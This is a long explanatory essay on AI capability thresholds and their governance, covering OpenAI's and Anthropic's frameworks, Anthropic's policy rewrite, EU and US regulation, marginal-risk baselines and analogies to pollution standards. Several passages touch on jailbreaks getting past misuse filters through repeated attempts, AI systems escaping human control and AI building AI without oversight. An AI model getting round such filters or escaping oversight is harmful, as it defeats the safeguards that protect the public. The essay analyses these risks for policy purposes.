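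For each risk, the Code also requires a company to define at least one tier that the model has not reached. The company must estimate when it expects to have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached. Astra has in effect reached the highest of OpenAI's three tiers for cyberattack, so OpenAI would apparently need a fourth to satisfy the Code.

The Code also led OpenAI to bring back persuasion, which it had dropped from its *Preparedness Framework*. Harmful manipulation is one of the Code's four risks, so OpenAI includes it in the *Frontier Governance Framework*, where it calls its approach "exploratory" and argues that monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand. OpenAI describes what a model at each tier could do for the other risks but not for manipulation, and it is hard to see how this satisfies a requirement for measurable tiers.

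### Changing your own threshold

Developers have often reworded their thresholds, and none of these laws requires them to get permission first.

| Regime | What a company must do | What officials can do |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Publish the new framework and a justification within 30 days of a "material modification" | Penalise a company that fails to publish, or that breaks the framework in force |
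| New York, RAISE Act | Much the same, from January 2027 | Much the same |
| EU Code of Practice | Record what changed and why, and give the AI Office the full new version within five business days | Question the change, demand stronger safeguards, and fine a company that breaches the AI Act |

The law firm DLA Piper (2025) points out that SB 53 does not define a "material modification". Raising a threshold from helping students to helping specialists would presumably count, but a company could present new wording as a clarification. The deadline, as written, would also let a company raise a threshold, release a model under the new one the next day, and explain the change four weeks later.

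The EU's rules are stricter mainly because an official has the full document and can object. The *Code of Practice for GPAI* often expects companies to use at least the state of the art, so a company that loosened a threshold while its competitors kept theirs would have to explain why. The case against loosening is much weaker if all the companies do it together.

### Approval without a published threshold

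The US government has been deciding on individual models without stating a threshold. Executive Order 14409 set up a voluntary review of frontier models before release. At the government's request, OpenAI first offered GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had cleared it for a broad launch. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, describes this as formalising government approval for releases.

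The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) wrote in August that the administration was "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria". Five Democratic senators raised the same problem in a letter that month (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026). A system like this can still distinguish between models when all of them are dangerous, because officials look at each one. But a company can't know in advance what it has to show, and outsiders can't check whether officials treat similar models alike.

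### Three bills in Congress

In a September letter published by ARI (2026), a coalition of advocacy groups urged the Senate to let the government, rather than AI companies, set binding safety standards. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three major proposals that members of Congress had put forward by early December. None has become law, but all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

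| Proposal | What a developer would have to do | If every frontier model is above the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Publish information and submit to independent checks, with no binding federal safety standards | A duty for all |
| MONITOR Act | Get approval before releasing an advanced model | A licence decision for each model |
| SAFE AI Act, draft | Let government evaluators test models before internal or external use, and meet government safety standards | A test for each model, with the power to block any that seems too dangerous |

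The July version of the FRONTIER Act shows how a law can treat companies differently even when all of them exceed its threshold. It covered any developer that had trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). Further duties depended on revenue and spending, according to the commentary *Congress moves at tech pace*. Developers with $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI development spending over three years would also need a safety framework and a yearly audit. Those with $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending, about five companies, would have to retain a licensed outside organisation for continuous assessment.

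These tiers measure a company's ability to pay for oversight, which is only loosely related to how dangerous its models are. A small company with an unusually efficient method could build a model as capable as a large company's and face much lighter requirements, or none if it used fewer than 10^26 operations. The July bill would have let officials change the coverage thresholds and let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model even when only its developer was using it, as *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* explains. It would also have blocked new state laws in the same areas, but the revised version leaves stronger state laws in place.

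Senator Adam Schiff announced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. Under the Act, independent organisations would do the verification, and the government would decide whether a model could be released. Hashim and colleagues consider this in effect a formal version of the administration's current practice. The Act alone would not make release decisions consistent, because the regulator would also need to publish what it requires of a model that has already crossed every existing threshold.

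The SAFE AI Act is the only one of the three with a Republican sponsor. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) promises civil penalties and emergency power to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". The draft would also let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's AI testing body, limit how fast a developer's models gain capabilities, or how much goes into developing them. A developer that had long since crossed every fixed threshold could then still exceed a limit by improving its models too quickly. A limit on the speed of improvement would need an agreed measure of capability, which METR and Anthropic have found hard to produce even for one company.

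The draft's emergency power would take effect almost immediately, but most of its other provisions would take effect after 18 months. Claude Opus 4, the first model that Anthropic treated as past its biological threshold, came out only about 18 months before the draft.

### Capabilities that nobody may build

Most of these rules let a developer cross a threshold if it takes enough care. Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (December 2026) calls for an "evidence-based conversation" about whether the most dangerous capabilities should be off limits altogether. It proposes mandatory government testing of the most advanced models before release. It also proposes legislation that gives governments a series of powers in advance, beginning with demands for information, testing and safeguards, and ending with restrictions on computing power or stronger public control.

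Microsoft is more definite about AI systems that do AI research, and wants limits that tighten as these systems become more autonomous and capable. People could still use AI to help with research they direct. Its main concern is AI that builds ever more capable AI without meaningful human oversight.

If a law banned a capability that every frontier model had, every frontier developer would be breaking it. A ban on models that can help novices make known biological weapons would outlaw nearly all of today's leading models, including many that their developers placed above that threshold only as a precaution. The government would have to order those models withdrawn, exempt them, or set the prohibited level above what they can do.

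Developers also often discover what a model can do only after they have trained it. By the time OpenAI suspected that Astra was Critical, the model existed and someone could have stolen it. A ban on a capability would therefore need to take effect at an earlier warning level, with the uncertainty that involves. Banning an activity is more practical, because a company knows whether it is letting AI systems train their successors unsupervised, and can stop.

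## What can a threshold still do when nearly everything is above it?

A threshold can be used to sort cases into two groups, trigger a safeguard, ban something, set a goal, or show how far a case is from that goal. When nearly everything is above the threshold, it no longer sorts cases usefully, and a ban becomes very hard to enforce. But safeguards it has already triggered can stay in place, and it can still serve as a goal even if few cases meet it. The distance from the threshold is also still informative, provided somebody measures it.

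### Sorting: how much the line tells us

Information theory measures in bits how much an answer tells us. One bit is what we learn from the toss of a fair coin. If a share *p* of all cases is above a threshold, learning which side a particular case is on gives us, on average:

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

| Share of cases above the threshold | Average information |
|---|---|
| 50 per cent | 1 bit |
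| 90 per cent | 0.47 bits |
| 99 per cent | 0.08 bits |

The 0.08 in the last row is an average over two possible answers. If 99 per cent of cities exceed the WHO guideline, learning that a city exceeds it gives us about 0.01 bits. Learning that a city meets it gives us 6.6 bits, but that happens only once in a hundred times. Similarly, we learn little when Anthropic places another leading model above its threshold for known weapons, and we learned more in October 2025 when it placed Claude Haiku 4.5 below it.

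The formula gives the same result whether the rare cases are above or below the threshold. A threshold that only 1 per cent of cases exceed also carries 0.08 bits, but it can be very useful if those cases are the ones that need attention, as with CDC's reference value for lead in children's blood. When nearly every case exceeds the threshold, it picks out the few that need no attention. If 99 out of a hundred cities exceed it, an inspector who has time to visit only ten still has 99 to choose from.

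### Triggers, bans and goals

A threshold that triggers safeguards has served its purpose once a model crosses it, as long as nobody removes the safeguards afterwards. Anthropic has promised to keep ASL-3 protections or better, which makes them the minimum for its later models above the threshold. Raising that minimum requires a higher threshold, and after Astra, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has none left for cyberattack.

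A threshold that nearly everything exceeds is least useful as the basis for a ban, because a regulator would have to withdraw or exempt almost all of it. Bans are still practical for things that people can stop doing. For example, the EU could ban manufacturers from using BPA in food packaging, even though it could hardly forbid Europeans to exceed EFSA's limit for BPA.

A threshold that nearly everything exceeds can still serve as a goal, but capability thresholds make poor goals. A city above the WHO guideline wants to get below it. An AI developer does not usually want to make its model less capable, because the biological skills that could help someone make a weapon are closely related to those that help researchers discover drugs, as the Frontier Model Forum points out. The developer wants to reduce the risk that remains after safeguards, so a useful goal has to measure that risk. One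 possible measure is the share of forbidden requests that a model answers when testers use jailbreaks, which OpenAI measured for Astra.

### Distance needs a unit

Suppose that 99 of a region's 100 cities exceed the WHO guideline of 5 µg/m³, and that we group the cities by WHO's interim targets. One city is at or below 5, 19 are between 5 and 10, and 20 are in each of the four higher bands (10 to 15, 15 to 25, 25 to 35, and above 35). Knowing a city's band gives about 2.4 bits of information, roughly 30 times as much as knowing whether it exceeds the guideline.

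Capability thresholds rarely let people measure how far a model has exceeded them. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, compared the cyber thresholds in company frameworks and found many of them only weakly connected to evidence. They want quantitative thresholds so that people can tell when a model is getting close. Such thresholds would also let people measure how far past them a model has gone.

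One policy in their comparison comes close. Magic, a company that develops AI for programming, included among its criteria a tenfold cut in what it costs an expert attacker to find new software flaws or break critical infrastructure. A fourfold cut would fall short of that threshold, and a fortyfold cut would far exceed it. Nobody can make the same comparison with OpenAI's "many hardened real-world critical systems". In the *AI Safety Index* (2025), an assessment of AI companies by the non-profit Future of Life Institute, reviewers listed measurable thresholds and clearly defined triggers for safeguards among the basic requirements that companies still failed to meet.

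Even a unit is no help once a test has saturated, as many of Anthropic's and METR's have.

### What happened when the line divided places

Researchers can best study whether a threshold changes behaviour when some places are above it and others are not. In 2005 the EPA designated 208 of more than 3,000 American counties as failing its annual standard of 15 µg/m³ for fine particles. The agency could then withhold federal money and deny permits to polluting plants.

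*Clean Identification?* (Sager and Singer, 2023) shows that dirtier places were getting cleaner faster anyway, so comparing the fall in pollution in the failing counties with the fall elsewhere gives a misleading estimate of the effect. Among the counties that had passed, pollution also fell faster in the dirtier ones, and designation could not have been the cause there.

They therefore compared small neighbourhoods that had started with similar pollution but differed in whether EPA had designated them. There were many such pairs because, when one monitor exceeds the standard, EPA usually designates the whole metropolitan area, including parts with fairly clean air. Between 2001–2003 and 2006–2008, designation lowered fine particles by 0.4 µg/m³, or 3 per cent. The usual method gave an estimate three times as large, but two other methods that allowed for existing trends agreed with the lower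 figure. The effect was larger in the most polluted areas.

The finding also means that Currie, Voorheis and Walker probably overestimated how much designations narrowed the gap in exposure between Black and white Americans. Sager and Singer attribute less than half as much of the narrowing to designations when they use their preferred method instead of the usual one.

On WHO's slope, a reduction of 0.4 µg/m³ corresponds to about 0.3 per cent fewer deaths. That gain is small for each resident but worth having across 208 counties. It includes only the extra effect of being on the failing side, and leaves out anything the standard achieved in every county. If all the counties had failed, Sager and Singer would have had no similar neighbourhoods on the other side to compare. It is therefore harder to tell whether a threshold works when everyone exceeds it.

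### What happened when nearly everything carried a warning

California's Proposition 65, which voters passed in 1986, comes much closer to setting a threshold that everything exceeds. The state lists about 900 chemicals that cause cancer, birth defects or reproductive harm, and companies must warn people whose exposure from a product could reach harmful amounts. A company can avoid the warning by keeping the chemical below a "safe harbor" level.

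The warnings are everywhere, but nobody knows exactly how many there are because no public agency checks. The Los Angeles Times (2020) concluded that they hardly help shoppers choose between two products, because a product with a warning and one without could each pose a high risk, a low risk or none.

Lawsuits are one reason for this. Companies agreed to 829 settlements in 2018, worth $35 million. According to the law firm Steptoe, which criticises the state's account of the law, many companies post warnings purely as a precaution. Such a warning doesn't change the product, whereas Anthropic's precautionary designation of Claude Opus 4 brought stronger safeguards.

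The law nevertheless seems to have changed what manufacturers put in their products. Silent Spring Institute's *Companies quietly switching out toxic product ingredients in response to California law* (2025) describes a study based on interviews with 32 business leaders at large manufacturers and retailers. Seventy-eight per cent of them said that Proposition 65 had prompted businesses to reformulate products. Among the manufacturers, 81 per cent used the state's list to decide which chemicals to avoid, and 63 per cent said that the law also led them to reformulate products sold outside California. They acted mainly because they hated the idea of telling customers that a product contained something that causes cancer.

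The New Lede's *Postcard from California* (2025) quotes a former deputy director of the state agency that runs the programme, who made a similar point. He said the visible warnings were about 10 per cent of the law, and the incentive to reformulate products was most of the rest.

Thirty-two interviews can show how the law influences a company but not how much exposure it prevents. Knox, Schwarzman and Rudel (2024), in *Trends in NHANES Biomonitored Exposures in California and the United States*, looked for the effect on exposure in blood and urine samples from a national health survey. The study covered 37 chemicals, 26 of them on the state's list, and levels fell after listing both in California and across the country, according to The University Network's *New Study Shows California’s Proposition 65 Reduces Exposure to Toxic Chemicals Nationwide*.

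We would expect exposure to fall nationwide if companies sold the same reformulated product in every state, but also if something else was driving these chemicals out of use. No part of the country was unaffected, so we have no comparison to separate the two explanations. The chemicals included PFAS, some of which manufacturers had been phasing out since 2000 for other reasons. Silent Spring Institute's *People’s exposure to toxic chemicals declined in the U.S.* also discloses that part of the study's funding came from payments in Proposition 65 lawsuits. There is fairly good evidence that the law changed companies' behaviour, but weaker evidence that it lowered exposure.

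The threshold is almost useless to shoppers, but it seems to influence manufacturers because they can change a recipe to get back below it and remove the warning. AI developers are much less able to do this, since getting back below a biological threshold would probably mean building a model that is worse at biology.

### Ten small steps

The thresholds discussed so far stay fixed while models or people move past them. A developer can instead count only marginal risk, the risk that its model adds to what is already available, which raises the threshold with every release.

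*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, a 2025 paper by Alaga and Chen, describes two baselines for measuring the risk a model adds. A "pre-AI" baseline is a world without modern AI, such as one with only the technology of 2023. A "post-AI" baseline also includes the most dangerous models already released. Alaga and Chen found that developers were inconsistent about which baseline they used, and warned that with a post-AI baseline, each model can look safe while the total danger becomes unacceptable.

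Suppose the chance of a catastrophic attack was 1 per cent a year in 2023, and each new model is allowed to add at most 0.5 percentage points. Ten models come out one after another, and each adds 0.4 points to the risk at the time of its release.

| Model | Yearly chance of an attack after its release | Added to the chance just before | Added since 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1.4% | 0.4 points | 0.4 points |
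| Second | 1.8% | 0.4 points | 0.8 points |
| Fifth | 3.0% | 0.4 points | 2.0 points |
| Tenth | 5.0% | 0.4 points | 4.0 points |

All ten models pass on the post-AI baseline, but only the first passes on the pre-AI baseline, where the increase reaches eight times the allowance by the tenth model. If another company then releases an equally capable model that attackers use in place of the tenth, the new model's measured marginal risk is zero, even though it would have failed badly if it had come out first.

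The total grows even faster if the allowance is a percentage of the existing risk. Ten models that each raise the chance of an attack by a fifth take it from 1 per cent to 6.2 per cent, and the later models add much more risk than the early ones. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung therefore recommend in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* that companies state marginal risk in absolute terms. They point out that a 5 per cent rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5 per cent rise in deaths from shark attacks. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns of exponential growth in risk and rejects comparison with earlier releases as a basis for publishing a model's weights. Publishing weights is also the hardest kind of release to reverse, because a company cannot take back downloaded copies.

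Air-quality standards avoid this problem by limiting total pollution. The WHO guideline applies to all the fine particles in a city's air, whatever their source, and large new plants in American areas that fail air-quality standards must offset their emissions. If each plant only had to show that it added little to the existing pollution, a city's air could become very dirty without any plant breaking a rule.

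### Which baseline developers use

In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) found that at least six of the thirteen organisations with safety frameworks took competitors' models into account in some way: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. Meta's wording went furthest, placing a model at its critical level only if a catastrophe "would not occur without this particular model". Taken literally, this rule means that two equally dangerous models would each keep the other below that level, although Williams and colleagues note that it is unclear how Meta applies it.

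Anthropic uses a fixed baseline to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold, but one that can move to decide what to do about it. For its novel weapons threshold, the baseline is what a team could do without the model, and Anthropic gives a world with only the best AI models of 2023 as an example. A competitor's release therefore doesn't bring a Claude model back below the threshold. But Anthropic's promises to delay a model depend partly on what competitors are doing.

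Marginal risk was still measured inconsistently in 2026. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists human performance, an earlier state of the world, a company's own previous model and competitors' models among the baselines in use. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), most evaluations do not systematically compare a model with existing alternatives. So a company that claims a small marginal risk may not have measured it.

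*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) first estimates the risk of an attack without language models, mostly from records of past incidents, and then adds the effect of AI. For dangers such as cyberattacks, this shows the total risk as well as the part AI adds. The method works less well for loss of control over an AI system, because there are no past incidents without AI from which to estimate a baseline.

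### When withholding a model does little

The argument for judging models by marginal risk is a serious one. If a terrorist can already download a model that explains how to make a weapon, a second company that withholds an equally capable model probably prevents very little harm. The company loses customers, and the public goes without the model's benefits. The Frontier Model Forum adds that a fixed baseline could handicap careful developers while others continue with weaker safeguards, and that threats change for reasons unrelated to AI.

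This argument depends on how easily attackers can switch to the other model. Williams and colleagues point out that attackers may not know which model is most dangerous, or may find a downloadable model harder to run than the chatbot they already use. They may also get more from two models with different strengths than from either alone. In any of these cases, a company that lowers its safeguards gives attackers help they did not have before.

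Switching matters less for other kinds of harm. If a chatbot sometimes gives dangerous medical advice, a second one with the same fault will harm its own users as well. If each of two models independently has a 1 per cent chance of escaping human control, the chance that at least one escapes is almost 2 per cent.

Companies also have to know that a competitor's model is as capable as their own and less well protected. They have trouble establishing how capable even their own models are, and competitors keep some of their safeguards secret. A company under commercial pressure may be inclined to believe that its competitor is careless.

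Williams and colleagues compare the problem to a worker who worked at five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two would have been enough to cause a fatal cancer. Each mine's operator can truthfully say that the worker would have become ill without exposure at that mine. Some courts would still hold all five liable, because accepting every operator's argument would lead to the absurd conclusion that none of them was responsible. The same problem arises when ten AI companies each decide that their own model makes no difference.

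The argument from marginal risk is therefore strongest for misuse when an equally capable model is demonstrably available and easy to use. Even then, the total risk may be unacceptable. Alaga and Chen recommend that developers state which baseline they use, publish more about what drives the risk, and prepare to reduce the total risk before it becomes unacceptable. If companies reported both baselines, readers of the ten-model example would see both the 4-point and 0.4-point figures.

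### Meaningless, or a general duty?

Critics of Proposition 65 say that a warning on everything means nothing. The same complaint about AI would be that a danger level every leading model has reached just describes leading models. The complaint is right that a threshold with a fixed baseline does little to sort models, since nearly all of them are above it. A moving baseline doesn't help, because it may put nearly all of them below the threshold.

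The other view is that when all frontier models exceed a threshold, the safeguards it requires become a general duty instead of a special measure. Anthropic introduced ASL-3 safeguards for one model that might be dangerous, and now anyone should expect such safeguards of a frontier model. The requirement is still useful when it applies to every model, just as fire doors are useful even though every large building needs them.

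Which view is right depends on what crossing the threshold triggers. A warning works by making one thing stand out from others, so each additional warning makes the rest less useful. Filters against weapons advice, however, are most useful when every dangerous model has them. If nine of ten equally capable models have good filters and the tenth has none, a determined attacker will look for the tenth, and the other nine filters will achieve much less than they could. Google's framework, which Williams and colleagues quote, describes some safeguards as effective only if all relevant organisations provide similar protection.

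The general-duty view is much stronger for such safeguards. But a duty has to bind all ten companies, and voluntary frameworks can't do that. OpenAI's clause on competitors could even have the opposite effect, because if one company releases an unprotected model, the other nine could have a reason to relax their filters.

A law could also require filters on every frontier model without relying on the threshold, which would then serve mainly to exempt weaker models. The threshold would not show when the filters need to be stronger. Anthropic designed ASL-3 with people of basic technical training in mind, and a duty set at that level would require nothing more of a model that could replace a world-leading weapons specialist.

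## Should thresholds follow the evidence of harm or what is feasible?

Regulators and AI developers can set a threshold where harm begins, however hard it is to stay below it, or at the best level achievable today. They can also publish both figures and enforce only the achievable one. The main test of these approaches in AI so far came in February 2026, when Anthropic moved from the first towards the third. It stopped promising to keep the risk from its models acceptable regardless of what competitors did.

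### The case for following harm

People can learn from a limit based on harm what they cannot find out for themselves. Those who live near a sterilising plant, for example, cannot measure their own risk of cancer from ethylene oxide. For years the plants complied with a limit that EPA had based on available technology, which could easily have reassured their neighbours even though the risk was above EPA's own benchmark. The EU's legal limit for fine particles could mislead people in the same way, because nearly everyone in EU cities lived with air that met the limit but exceeded WHO's guideline. If the only published figure follows current practice, people in a city that meets it know that their air is normal, but the harm it does is hard to notice because that harm is normal too.

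Harm-based limits also give people a reason to invent better controls. The health goal for brellin was 0.07 milligrams per litre of water, and the best affordable filters reached 0.2. Suppose an engineer thinks she can build one that reaches 0.05. If the legal limit is 0.2, no town has to buy her filter, and she may never recover the cost of developing it. If the law will require 0.07 from a fixed date, every town above that level is a potential customer. Anthropic's filters against weapons advice also began with a requirement that existing controls didn't meet. In 2023, before it had built the filters, the company promised strong protection against misuse. It would probably have promised much less if it had considered only what it could already do.

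People who favour harm-based limits can also question what "feasible" means. Holden Karnofsky, who led Anthropic's rewrite, saw no plausible way for the company to protect its models against state hackers within about two years, unless it paused development, perhaps for years, or restricted the models so tightly that the effect was much the same. On his account, the protection was infeasible only if the company intended to keep building. Similarly, a factory that cannot clean its smoke could close, and a regulator who rules that out has decided that the factory's output is worth the harm to its neighbours. That decision may be right, but it is a value judgement, and the word "feasible" makes it sound like a technical fact.

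### The case for following what is feasible

Officials often fail to enforce a limit that nobody can meet. The American law that required an "ample margin of safety" from toxic air pollutants led to seven standards in twenty years, whereas the technology-based rules that replaced it covered most of heavy industry.

A developer can change its own rules more easily than a legislature can change a law. In October 2024 Anthropic reviewed its first year under its policy and reported several lapses, all of which it considered minor. It had finished one round of tests three days late. Some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. In one area the tests could not establish the sixfold safety buffer. Anthropic dropped that figure and extended the time between rounds of tests from three months to six. The three-day delay hardly matters, but the changes are what advocates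 of feasible limits would predict when a company's staff cannot meet its rules.

Limits that nobody can meet may also lead people to measure less honestly. If exceeding a threshold would be ruinous, everyone involved in measuring has a reason not to find that a model has exceeded it. EPA avoided listing pollutants for much the same reason. Karnofsky felt this pressure at Anthropic. Under the old policy, declaring a model past one of the higher thresholds could have forced the company to pause alone, which he thought would be very costly and do the public little good. He does not believe the pressure led Anthropic to unreasonable conclusions, but he wanted to remove it. If he is right, the public can learn less about the danger under a very strict threshold than under a modest one.

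Anthropic's best-known argument is that if a careful developer pauses, less careful competitors may set the pace of AI development. Suppose, for illustration, that a careful developer's models add 1 percentage point to the yearly chance of a catastrophe, and two careless rivals add 3 points each, for a total of 7. If the careful developer stops and nothing else changes, the total falls to 6. The pause increases the overall danger only if the rivals' combined risk then rises by more than 1 point. That could happen if they took over the developer's customers and engineers, or if they lost safety research that they would have copied. A more careful developer removes less risk by pausing, so a smaller rise in its rivals' risk would outweigh the benefit. Nobody has measured how large that rise would be.

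### The case for publishing both

American water law sets both a health goal and an enforceable limit, and WHO publishes interim targets along with its guideline. One advantage of separate figures is that anyone can see why one has changed. If a new filter brings brellin down to 0.1 milligrams per litre, the limit falls from 0.2 to 0.1 and the goal stays at 0.07. If toxicologists instead run the missing experiment at 3 milligrams and find healthy rats, the goal rises to 0.21, and a town with 0.2 milligrams in its water now meets it, although its water has not changed. If regulators published a single figure that mixed harm with cost, residents could not tell whether a change reflected better filters, new evidence or successful lobbying. Outsiders have had this difficulty with the capability thresholds that Anthropic and OpenAI have reworded.

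Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) comes close to this approach by separating the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. It also requires the company's risk reports to discuss whether Anthropic meets those recommendations. Anthropic hopes that publicising any gap will make the public more aware of the danger and lead to better policy. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports a simpler example in which the gap can be measured. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants developers to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before they use a much more powerful model to build the next one. Anthropic itself will try a wait of 14 days, which is between about a sixth and a quarter of that.

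The three approaches lead to different decisions when a developer has a dangerous model and cannot yet protect it adequately. Suppose a model could replace the rare specialists needed to develop a new biological weapon, but the developer's security falls short of SL4, the level meant to stop most operations by state hackers.

| Approach | What the developer does | What the public learns |
|---|---|---|
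| Follow harm | Waits until the security is ready | The model is too dangerous to release yet |
| Follow what is feasible | Releases the model with the best safeguards it can run now | The developer meets the current standard |
| Publish both | Releases the model with the same safeguards | The developer meets the current standard but falls short of the level it considers safe |

At first, publishing both a harm-based threshold and a feasible one protects people no better than publishing only the feasible one. It helps only if people use the harm-based one to press for more protection, and they may get used to the gap instead. American law guards against this by tying EPA's enforceable limit to its health goal. Anthropic sets target dates for particular safety projects, but not for meeting its industry-wide recommendations as a whole.

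### The argument over Anthropic's rewrite

Karnofsky helped METR develop the idea of these policies in 2023 and joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025. He says the main aims were to make companies build safeguards quickly, to try out practices that laws could later require, and to build agreement about the dangers. He says a pause by a single company was never one of the main aims.

In his account, the old policy worked when a goal was hard but within reach. Protecting Claude against jailbreaks took work from many teams with different managers and priorities, including those who handled customers' complaints about wrongly blocked requests and those who worked with other companies that offer Claude on their platforms. A publicly declared goal got them to cooperate. The next goal, protection against states, seemed so distant that staff lost their sense of urgency. They could either try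 projects that were unlikely to succeed or make ordinary improvements and hope that the threshold was still far off.

The new policy therefore includes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals that Anthropic considers ambitious but achievable. The goals are not binding, though the company says it will try not to weaken one just because it can't meet it. Critics expected Anthropic to do less once it no longer had to stop work if it fell short. Karnofsky replies that the threat of having to stop never made staff put safety goals above everything else, and that they still have a strong incentive to avoid embarrassment and annoyed managers.

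The early results modestly favour Karnofsky. By April 2026 Anthropic had met two of its goals, launching some security research projects and writing an internal report, but both were fairly easy. A later success is more impressive. In February Anthropic set a goal of finding jailbreaks in its chemical and biological filters at least as well as all the outsiders it pays to look for them, by January 2027. It had only "moderate confidence" that it would succeed. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that Anthropic reached the goal on 6 October, after comparing an automated system with outsiders' findings from April to September. However, Anthropic chose the goal and judged the result itself, and meeting an achievable goal early cannot show how much more a stricter one would have produced.

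Critics complain most that Anthropic broke its promise. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) had called itself "a public commitment". Critics say that Anthropic employees repeatedly described the policy as binding, that people made career decisions partly on that basis, and that the company benefited from a belief it did little to correct. They also say it dropped the commitment just as it was about to matter. According to Semafor, one executive said it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead", but that is when a promise to stop is most needed.

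Anthropic's defenders answer that the company could always revise the policy, and that the old version already allowed it to lower its safeguards if a competitor behaved dangerously. GovAI's analysis shows that in 2023 this exception covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version extended it to any competitor about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection. The 2026 rewrite went much further in the same direction.

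Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic is responsible for the impression that it had bound itself, but he wants people to judge the new policy on its merits. Even if the new policy is better, the critics seem to be right about trust. A promise to hold back is useful in a race because rivals and governments can plan around it. Anthropic still promises to delay in certain circumstances, but outsiders now have less reason to rely on that promise.

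GovAI's analysts were rather negative about the rewrite at first and became more positive as they studied it. They considered three options. Anthropic could have kept the promise and paused, which would have put it behind its competitors. It could have kept the promise and used the exception, which would have tempted it to argue that its models added little risk even when they added a lot. They preferred the third option, which was to drop the promise openly and publish more about its decisions. They had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause, so they felt that less had been lost than other critics did.

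They still had serious concerns. They thought a pause would be harder to ignore and cause more alarm than a report in which a company admits to an unacceptable risk and justifies going ahead. They also thought Anthropic could have promised more without depending on anyone else, such as a minimum number of staff for its safety goals or a board vote before it deploys a highly capable model. Those commitments are feasible by any definition, so their absence weakens the claim that the company had promised as much as it could.

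Karnofsky doubts that a pause would have caused the right kind of alarm. He expected test results to stay ambiguous for a long time, and thought a company that paused during that period would look alarmist and encourage its competitors. Critics reply that Anthropic is partly responsible for the political mood, and that a company forced by competition to take risks should say so loudly and demand rules for everyone. GovAI argues more mildly that, by Anthropic's own reasoning, the company should have pushed harder for regulation.

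If, as Karnofsky argues, a company cannot assess its models fairly when the answer might force it to stop, another possible solution is to keep that consequence and have outsiders do the assessment. They would need enough access and skill, and when Anthropic rewrote its policy it said that no well-established organisations existed to do such reviews.

### Anthropic delays a model anyway

On 30 November 2026, nine months after the rewrite, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the training of its next-generation model by at least six weeks. The company wanted time to better protect the model's weights and improve its alignment, meaning how well its behaviour matches what people intend and value. Anthropic may extend the delay if it is not satisfied by January. Nolan reports that the company had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than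 100 others.

*Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes Amodei on two further delays. Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models because its misuse filters were not yet good enough for more capable models. It had also limited its own employees' use of a model while it strengthened monitoring.

Amodei described the training delay as a precaution, not a response to an incident. Anthropic had not announced that any model was past the automated-research threshold, the only one that can oblige it to delay, and on 2 December it still listed the July version of its policy as current. Defenders of the rewrite can therefore point out that the company held back without a rule that forced it to, while those who preferred the old promise can reply that the delay shows holding back was possible.

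The six-week pause is limited evidence for either side. The old policy might have required a pause of years, and Amodei has not published a test that outsiders could use to tell when the new safeguards are good enough. The cost is also unclear. Amodei called such delays costly, but Anthropic's shares rose by about 7 per cent when the market opened that day. Other news may have contributed, but the rise does not support the fear that investors would punish a short pause.

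### Which lessons from pollution carry over?

Pollution does its harm steadily and across whole populations, which suits gradual improvement. On WHO's nearly straight line between fine particles and deaths, a city that goes from 35 to 25 µg/m³ gains about as much as one that goes from 15 to 5. Regulators can also watch the results and correct a limit that was too loose. The AI catastrophes that developers fear are rare events that nobody has yet observed. If the chance of one were 0.5 per cent a year, twenty years would still pass without one about nine times out of ten:

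0.995²⁰ = 0.90

Developers could follow ordinary practice for decades without a disaster and still be taking a risk that most people would refuse. This is a reason to base thresholds on possible harm, because developers won't learn from experience that a limit is too loose until it is too late. But without past disasters, nobody can calculate the right limit, so advocates of feasibility-based limits doubt that a harm-based one can guide decisions.

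Health limits mostly restrict exposure, whereas a model can be above a capability threshold and still pose little risk because of its safeguards. This favours publishing two figures, one for what the model can do and one for the danger that remains when its safeguards are working. The second figure is harder to estimate than the pollution left by a water filter, because people look for ways around safeguards. A filter that removes 99 per cent of brellin leaves 1 per cent in the water. If a filter on an AI model stops 99 per cent of attempts to get dangerous advice, and each attempt is independent, a person who tries 100 times has a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. Developers can lower that chance by banning people who keep trying, but they cannot treat the filter's average performance as the remaining risk.

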